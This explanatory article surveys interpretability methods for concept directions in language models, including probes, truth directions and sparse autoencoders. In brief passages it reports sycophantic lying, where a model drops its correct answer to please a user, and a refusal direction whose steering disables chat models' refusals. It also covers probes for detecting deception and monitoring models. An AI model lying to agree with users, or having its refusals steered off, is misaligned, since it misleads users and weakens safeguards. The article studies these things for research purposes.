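# Geometric methods for finding interpretable directions in large language models, compared with linear probes and sparse dictionaries

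## What a concept direction is and how to test one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers encode. Many human concepts, such as grammatical number, sentiment and the truth of a statement, seem to correspond to directions in the space of these lists, with the concept growing stronger one way along the direction and weaker the other way. These are called concept directions. An engineer with a reliable concept direction could check whether the concept is present in a model's computation, and add or remove it without retraining the model.

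Linear probes learn concept directions from labelled examples, sparse dictionary learning extracts large numbers of them without labels, and geometric methods find them by imposing structure on the model's representation space, such as a different measure of angle. Two methods can return different directions for the same concept from the same data, and both can be right, because one direction may work better for detecting the concept and the other for changing it.

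### From tokens to probabilities

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a simple layer as the map $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx+b)$, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate. These layers alternate with attention layers, which mix information across positions, so "keys" in "The keys on the table" can affect what the model computes at "table". An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

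After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with its output word vectors, or unembeddings, one for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. A token whose vector points the same way as the activation gets a high score. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, write this as

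$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

where $f(x)$ is the final activation for the text $x$ and $g(y)$ is the unembedding of the token $y$.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of three words: "king" at (1, 1), "queen" at (1, −1) and "table" at (−1, 0). If the text is "The ruler of a kingdom is a" and the final activation is (2, 0.5), the words' scores are 2.5, 1.5 and −2, which give probabilities of about 72.5, 26.7 and 0.8 per cent. Subtracting (0, 1) from the activation moves it to (2, −0.5), which swaps the probabilities of "king" and "queen" and leaves "table" at 0.8 per cent. In this model, the vertical axis is a concept direction for gender. Changing activations while a model runs in order to change its output is called steering.

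### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea predates today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding the same vector to either masculine word gives roughly its feminine counterpart. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stated the idea for neural networks in general in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the name "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

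The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode many concepts as directions. When several concepts are present, the activation is a sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly it is present. The hypothesis requires the activation to be linear in the strengths $x_i$, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the strengths can be any nonlinear function of the text.

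The strength of this claim depends on what "many" means. A strong version, covering all concepts, already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues object that a weaker version, covering only some concepts, cannot be refuted, because any concept that fails can be treated as an exception. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset for every claim.

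Whether a test finds linear structure can depend on the labels, the dataset and how often the examples occur in the training text. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The probes told black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which looks like evidence against a linear code. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at one of the middle layers rose to 99 per cent. GloVe, a set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75 per cent of analogies of the king-and-queen type, but fewer than 30 per cent on a larger test. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive.

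Concept directions also have some theoretical support. Jiang and colleagues study a simplified model in which each concept is either on or off, and a text fixes some concepts and leaves others open. They prove that if the trained model gets the odds of an open concept right regardless of the other concepts, then all pairs of words that differ only in that concept differ along parallel lines, at least within the subspace that such texts span. They also show that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights, favours parallel lines even where that condition fails. However, the result concerns the last layer, while Lee and colleagues note that in experiments, linear structure is usually clearest in the middle layers, a mismatch that nobody has yet explained.

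### More concepts than dimensions

A space with $n$ dimensions can have only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to represent far more than $n$ concepts. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not exactly orthogonal. Levine illustrates this with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, the activation is the sum of their unit vectors, and its dot product with direction 1 is 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference. Concepts 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart, so if they occur together, the dot product drops to 0.19 and concept 1 appears almost absent. In a space this small, the scheme can represent little more than one concept at a time.

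The number of directions that can be orthogonal to one another within a given tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. If at most $s$ of $m$ concepts are present at once, and the $m$ directions are random and known, then roughly $s\log(m/s)$ dimensions are enough to recover the concepts' strengths exactly. Interpretability researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they have to infer the directions and the strengths together.

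The evidence for superposition comes mostly from small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five inputs of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the inputs were usually all present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each input was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

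### Uneven spread

Activations also spread unevenly through their space, with their variance concentrated in a few directions. This is called anisotropy, and an even spread is called isotropy. Many papers measure anisotropy with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes token vectors that lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity.

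Part of that similarity can be an artefact. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) describes earlier work in which subtracting the average from all vectors left them almost perfectly isotropic. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) instead attributes the high similarities to a few "rogue" coordinates that dominate the calculation. On either account, the angle between two raw activations partly reflects how all the activations are distributed, so it is risky to read it as a similarity of meaning.

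### Two groups of points

The shape of the cloud matters just as much for finding a direction. Suppose one group of activations has a concept and another lacks it. Both groups have variance 4 along the horizontal axis, variance 1 along the vertical axis and no correlation between the two, so they share the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. The difference in means is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Suppose it is (2, 1) here.

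A linear classifier takes the dot product of each point with some vector $w$ and splits the groups at a threshold. The horizontal axis holds most of the distance between the centres, but it also holds most of the scatter, so a good classifier gives it less weight. Fisher's linear discriminant, the classical solution, multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (2/4,\ 1/1) = (0.5,\ 1)$$

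The cosine between (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) is $2/(\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{1.25}) = 0.8$, an angle of about 37 degrees.

The direction that best detects a concept need not be the one along which the data move when the concept changes. In this example, the discriminant (0.5, 1) detects the concept better than the difference in means (2, 1). Along (2, 1) the centres are 5 apart and the standard deviation within each group is $\sqrt{17}$, about 4.1. Along (0.5, 1) the centres are only 2 apart, but the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4, so the separation is larger relative to the spread. If both groups are Gaussian, a random point with the concept outscores a random point without it 84 per cent of the time on the discriminant and 80 per cent of the time on the difference in means. The difference in means is better for moving points. Adding (2, 1) to every point of the first group moves that group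 exactly onto the second, while adding the best multiple of (0.5, 1) only reduces the distance between the centres from 2.2 to about 1.3.

Brain researchers encounter the same problem when they decode neural signals. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a hypothetical case with two measurements, where one equals the signal minus some noise and the other is the noise alone. The perfect predictor adds them with equal weights. If we read those weights as measures of relevance, the noise appears as relevant to the signal as the measurement that contains the signal. Multiplying the classifier by the covariance corrects this, and in the two-group example it turns (0.5, 1) back into (2, 1).

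Whitening a space means rescaling it so that the data vary equally in every direction. Halving the horizontal coordinate whitens the space in this example, making both variances 1 and the difference in means (1, 1). Neither axis is now noisier than the other, so the best classifier is also (1, 1). In the original coordinates, that classifier is (0.5, 1). *The Geometry of Nonlinear Embeddings in Kernel Discriminant Analysis* (2020) states the general rule that the linear discriminant is the difference in means after whitening. Whitening loses no information about the points, but it changes which directions count as close and which as perpendicular. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make a related choice in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, a measure of angle and length that they fit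 to the model's output words.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this gap in three real models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters each, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. An activation has thousands of coordinates and the researchers had fewer examples than that, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. They therefore added a multiple of the identity matrix:

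$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives something close to the discriminant, and a very large one gives the difference in means. The team varied $\lambda$ for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, and measured detection and steering at each value. Detection was best near the discriminant, where a random example with the concept outscored one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent at the difference in means. Steering was strongest much closer to the difference in means, in all three models and for both concepts.

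The size of the gap depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better. That gain vanished in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering, so it is weak evidence about sentiment itself. The best detector and the best steering direction still differed in this test.

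### Five tests of a direction

A direction can work well for one purpose and badly for another, so whether it is the right direction for a concept is at least five separate questions.

One test is whether the direction detects the concept on new data. The usual measure, quoted above, is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it; guessing gives 50 per cent. A pass means the information is present in the activation. The model may still not use it, because, as Levine warns, a probe can predict a concept by picking up something merely correlated with it.

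If steering along a direction changes the output as expected, that is evidence that the model uses the direction. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the claim that a model forms a linear representation with the claim that its later computation relies on it. In some cases both hold. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several chat models, in which a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off. A steering result also needs a control, since a large enough change in any direction will affect the output. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on factual questions and looked at wrong answers that the models did not give consistently. Steering raised the share of these that turned into "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and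 1 for a random direction at a strength that disturbed unrelated text equally.

One test of a concept direction is whether moving along it leaves other concepts unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property causal selectivity and includes it in the definition of a concept direction. A step of any size along the direction must leave the probability of every other concept $z$ unchanged, so that $\Pr(z \mid \ell + \alpha\bar\ell_m) = \Pr(z \mid \ell)$. The toy model with three words passes, since "table" stayed at 0.8 per cent. In a real model nobody can check every other concept, so researchers use proxies. Sadeghi and Becker measured how far each intervention shifted next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences and compared all directions at the same size of shift. They acknowledge that interventions that disturb neutral text equally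 may not disturb a particular task equally. Their push towards "unknown" also made the models abstain on 7, 3 and 1 per cent of the questions the models had previously answered correctly.

One test of a direction is whether people can tell what it means. With labelled data, the label supplies a name, but the name can be wrong. In the same experiment, "unknown" meant that none of six attempts at a question produced a correct answer. The three models declined to answer most of these questions (82, 92 and 68 per cent). According to the paper, the direction mainly separates questions that a model will abstain on from questions that it will answer correctly. That is different from a direction for missing knowledge. Without labels, there is no name to start from, so someone has to look at the examples on which a direction is active and think of one.

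One test of a direction is whether it reappears when someone runs the method again. The difference in means is a fixed formula, so it changes only with the sample of texts. A method that starts from random numbers can return a different answer each time, even on the same data. Levine reports that mathematicians have established when a dictionary of directions is unique, up to the order and scale of its entries: each activation must combine only a few entries, and the combinations must be well spread. Real activations break these conditions because concepts occur together, and a method may then merge two concepts into one direction. A stricter test is whether the direction also appears in a different model. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions between their three models with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The translated detectors kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance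 of the target model's own detector, while the translated difference in means kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text.

The three families of methods start from different assumptions, so different tests apply to them. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled concept. It assumes that a flat boundary separates examples with the concept from those without it, and someone must choose the concept in advance and label the examples. Dictionary learning assumes that each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed collection. It requires a great many activations but no labels, and the vectors found by its usual tool, the sparse autoencoder, must be named afterwards. Geometric methods make assumptions about the space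 itself, for example that the covariance of the output word vectors gives the right measure of angle, or that the values of a concept lie along a curve. Depending on the assumption, they require anything from the model's unembeddings alone to a new round of training.

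## Linear probes: the case of true and false statements

Training a linear probe requires labelled texts, and truth is easy to label because anyone can look up whether Paris is in France. A reliable truth direction would also be useful, since an engineer could use it to notice when a model writes something that its activations represent as false. Several groups have searched for such a direction since 2022, and their results conflict.

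### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical recipe. They took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and ran each one through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. At each of the 32 layers they kept the activation at the full stop, because attention lets that position gather information from the whole sentence. They then subtracted the average activation and fitted a logistic regression, which turns an activation $h$ into a probability that the statement is true:

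$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

Fitting means choosing the weights $w$ that make a loss as small as possible. With $y_i = 1$ for a true statement and $y_i = 0$ for a false one, the usual loss is

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

If $w\cdot h$ is 2, the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true. This adds 0.13 to the sum if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false, so confident mistakes increase the sum the most. The last term is regularization, which penalises long weight vectors. After training, $w$ is the probe's truth direction for that layer.

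Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements and tested on the other 478. The test set is essential because a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,116 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random. Regularization is also needed because, once the boundary separates the two groups, the first part of the loss keeps falling as $w$ gets longer, so the weights would grow forever without a penalty.

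The test-set metric is again the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and at 0 the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

### *The Geometry of Truth*

By 2023 there were several accurate truth probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann had found that Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on statements containing the word "not". It may have learned a feature that only correlated with truth in its training data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried again with simpler data. They used templates to write statements that a city is in a country, that a Spanish word means an English word, or that one number is larger than another. They added negated versions, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". In the false city statements, each country appeared as often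 as it did in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

Marks and Tegmark used patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, to decide where to look for a representation of truth. They gave the model a false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Some of the swaps that pushed the answer towards "TRUE" were at the city's name or the end of the prompt, as expected. Others were at the statement's last word and full stop, so they looked for truth there. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the full stop at layer 15.

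Their mass-mean probe uses the difference in means, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, as its direction and $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$ as the probability that a statement is true. For held-out statements from the training dataset, they insert the inverse covariance, giving $\sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$, which is Fisher's discriminant from the two-group example. They prove that logistic regression finds the same direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, when both groups are Gaussian with equal covariance and the data are unlimited. Logistic regression therefore tilts away from the difference in means whenever another feature varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction.

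Both kinds of probe transferred well between datasets in the two larger models. Probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. As a check, the researchers also trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as negated statements (after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion model gives France a higher probability than any other country). The truth probes were therefore not just measuring how plausible a text is.

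In the interventions, Marks and Tegmark showed the model two translations correctly labelled as true or false, then a third with no label. They shifted the activations at the end of the third along a probe's direction, scaling each shift so that it would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. A score of 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Each cell below gives the score for turning false into true, then for turning true into false.

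| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

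In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction was far more effective than the logistic regression direction, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. In the larger model, the gaps were smaller, and logistic regression did better in three of the eight comparisons.

The bottom row casts doubt on the claim that these shifts act on truth. A direction from text with no factual content scored about 0.7 at turning false into true in both models, and in the larger one it scored higher than the mass-mean direction from the city statements. On Spanish translations, truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so this experiment can hardly distinguish making a statement true from making it plausible. Marks and Tegmark call the bottom-row result surprising and do not explain it. They also say that they cannot use their simple statements to distinguish truth from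 what is "commonly believed".

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible reason why a model that only predicts text would keep track of truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, knowing whether the preceding text is true or false helps to predict what comes next. When they trained a one-layer model on such data, it first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a linear boundary.

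### Negation

Later work explains much of the trouble with "not". In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth moves an activation along two directions at once. Write $\tau = 1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p = 1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Their model of the activation is then

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is one whose sign flips under negation. In affirmative statements the difference in means between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$, and in negated ones it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. The dot product of the two is $4(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2)$. If $t_P$ is the longer vector, this is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements will rank negated ones backwards.

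Poulis and colleagues found that at layers 4 to 10, their city probe was nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In deeper layers, the general direction explained more than the flipping direction, and the probe also worked on negated statements. The two-dimensional picture may therefore describe a temporary stage in the computation. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2, where the directions separating true from false in affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

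Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute success on negation to the model's capability. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred to the negations on no topic in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and tested only one layer per model. For the 8-billion-parameter models that was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so a deeper layer might have given a better result. The direction can be quite robust in a larger model. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers fitted a truth direction once to Qwen3-32B, then applied it to copies fine-tuned to accept one of four rival descriptions and reject the other three. Negating a description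 moved its score the right way in all 12 cases they could test.

### New subjects and new kinds of lie

A probe may transfer to a new dataset only because it has learned wording that the two datasets share. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests for this with classifiers that use only the words of a statement, not the model's activations. When transferred from city statements to negated Spanish translations, such a classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published mass-mean probes had accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99. Shared wording therefore does not explain this transfer, though the pattern was different for two other transfers that the paper checked.

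Transfer gets worse when the model has to compute the answer. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities, which require no real counting, reached only 0.57. Transfer also got worse with longer sums. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple city statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement.

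Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead, using Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind worked well on others among definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user (AUROC about 0.55). A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a general direction exists in these activations, but no single dataset was enough to find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist.

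Part of the disagreement over whether truth has one direction or many comes from how people measure angles. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes most pairs of truth probes from different tasks as nearly orthogonal, but its cut-off is a cosine of 0.5, which still allows an angle of 60 degrees. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found smaller cosines, mostly below 0.17, in five models. Since activations vary mainly along a few directions, probes can differ greatly along the others without classifying anything differently. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data:

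$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is partly to be expected, since probes whose scores rise and fall together tend to get the same examples right. The correlation also cannot be used to predict transfer to a new domain in advance, because computing it requires a probe already trained there.

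All these tests apply a trained probe to new text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead trained new probes on altered text, so a poor score meant that true and false statements had become harder to separate even with a new probe. On simple statements, the AUROC started at 0.96 or more and fell steadily as typos, odd word order or translation made the text less like the models' training data. The same happened across four datasets and four model families. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical questions largely kept working after a change of register, but failed under negation and on another set of exam questions.

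### Other models and longer text

A probe's weights fit one layer of one model. Another model's activations may have a different number of dimensions, and even if the number is the same, the coordinates mean different things. Researchers therefore either train a new probe or translate the old one. Besides the translated directions of Sadeghi and Becker, the best evidence on moving probes between models concerns deception, which is a related but different concept. *Rift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.82 when a deception probe moved to another model family and the lies came from a different kind of prompt. Within one family the figure was 0.87. The result across families weakened when the researchers controlled for text length, so length may explain some of it.

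Linear probes give mixed results on longer text. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes probes that look for passages unsupported by the source text. On news summaries, a probe on Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught, and 1 is perfect). On a set of synthetic contradictions, probes on the same model's best layers reached only 0.70. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers Google's work on monitoring its own models, found that probes performed poorly on long contexts and conversations of several turns.

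Even a modest probe can help select correct answers. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers per trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55 per cent of the answers were correct. A probe trained only on simple factual statements accepted 80 per cent of the answers, and 64 per cent of those it accepted were correct.

### Reading a concept and using it

A probe that perfectly separates true statements from false ones on new data may still rely on information that the model never uses.

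A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the model represents the property being tested. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), when most probes were trained to predict grammatical properties. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. "Walk", for instance, might get the label "adjective" wherever it occurs. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

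*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnaturally easy to memorise, because each word always has the same label, whereas a real word's part of speech can change with context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Low control accuracy can therefore be due to the activations as well as the probe.

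A better control preserves the shortcut that the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to tell successful from failed activations in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ by position in the text, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate unchanged, and trained again. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. For truth, Bao and colleagues ran a simpler control, testing their four types of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the truth signal comes from training.

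A concept correlated with the one being probed for is harder to rule out, because it is also present in the activations and will pass any control of this kind. Researchers can address this by collecting data in which the two concepts are not correlated, such as negated statements for truth and plausibility. But each such dataset tests only an alternative that researchers have already thought of. Poulis and colleagues graded their tasks carefully but could not rule out an effect of sentence length, because their harder statements were also longer.

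The choice of layer can hide the problem. At layer 7, the city probe of Poulis and colleagues looked excellent on its own test set, and only the negated statements revealed the problem. It is safer to train a probe at every layer and choose the layer by its performance on a different dataset. A poor result at one layer also proves little, because probes work better at the middle layers, as Lee and colleagues describe.

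A linear probe can also fail to find a concept that the model represents. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small model on division modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model got about 95 per cent of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20 per cent, because the activations held the information in a form that the probe could not read.

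Only an intervention can show that the model uses a direction, and directions that are good detectors sometimes fail this test. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general truth direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction's accuracy as a detector did not predict this negative effect. However, both effects are small, and the questions were all factual, whereas the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy, so it may still matter for some other behaviour.

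### What probes cost

Training a probe takes little computation, because it only fits a few thousand weights to activations that the model computes anyway. Most of the effort goes into the labels. Ying and colleagues needed about 1,200 statements for most of their kinds of truth, and removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. For sycophantic lying, they had to question the model twice, with and without a user's opinion, and keep the cases in which it changed its answer. A probe needs many such datasets to stay accurate across tasks. According to Ying and colleagues, earlier work by Liu and others found that truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on others, and that training on more than 40 datasets prevented most of this loss.

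Linear probes need new labels for each concept, so they can't find a concept that nobody has thought to label. The probes trained on five kinds of truth gave no sign that their training data lacked sycophantic lying. Researchers found this gap only because they suspected it and built a dataset to check.

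## Sparse dictionary learning: the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Sparse dictionary learning doesn't need labels. It usually uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. A feature is one of these vectors, together with the rule for when it is active.

In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. Earlier SAEs had worked on much smaller models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one.

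### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, decides how active each feature is. For an activation $x$ and feature $i$, it computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector and $b_i$ is a constant that sets its threshold. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active with some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, adds up the dictionary vectors $d_i$ in these strengths, plus a constant vector $c$:

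$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every unit of activation, which pushes most activations to exactly zero. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise make it negligible by shrinking the activations and lengthening the dictionary vectors. Each feature has one vector for detection, $e_i$, and another for changing an activation, $d_i$. The best vectors for these two jobs also differed in the earlier example with two groups of points.

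Suppose an SAE has three dictionary vectors in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder vectors are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder adds a constant of −2 for the third feature only. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction from one feature. For (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −4 and 0, so only the first feature is active, and the reconstruction is again perfect.

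The same dictionary could also represent (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1). This is equally accurate, but the strengths add up to 7 instead of 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 instead of 0.5, so training favours the single vector, even if the model had combined two concepts.

The penalty also makes activations too small. Lowering the third feature's activation from 5 to 4.95 increases the error by 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the loss falls. Templeton and colleagues believe that this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harms their SAEs. Instead of using a penalty, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

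### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many features were dead, meaning that none of 10 million sample tokens activated them. These made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

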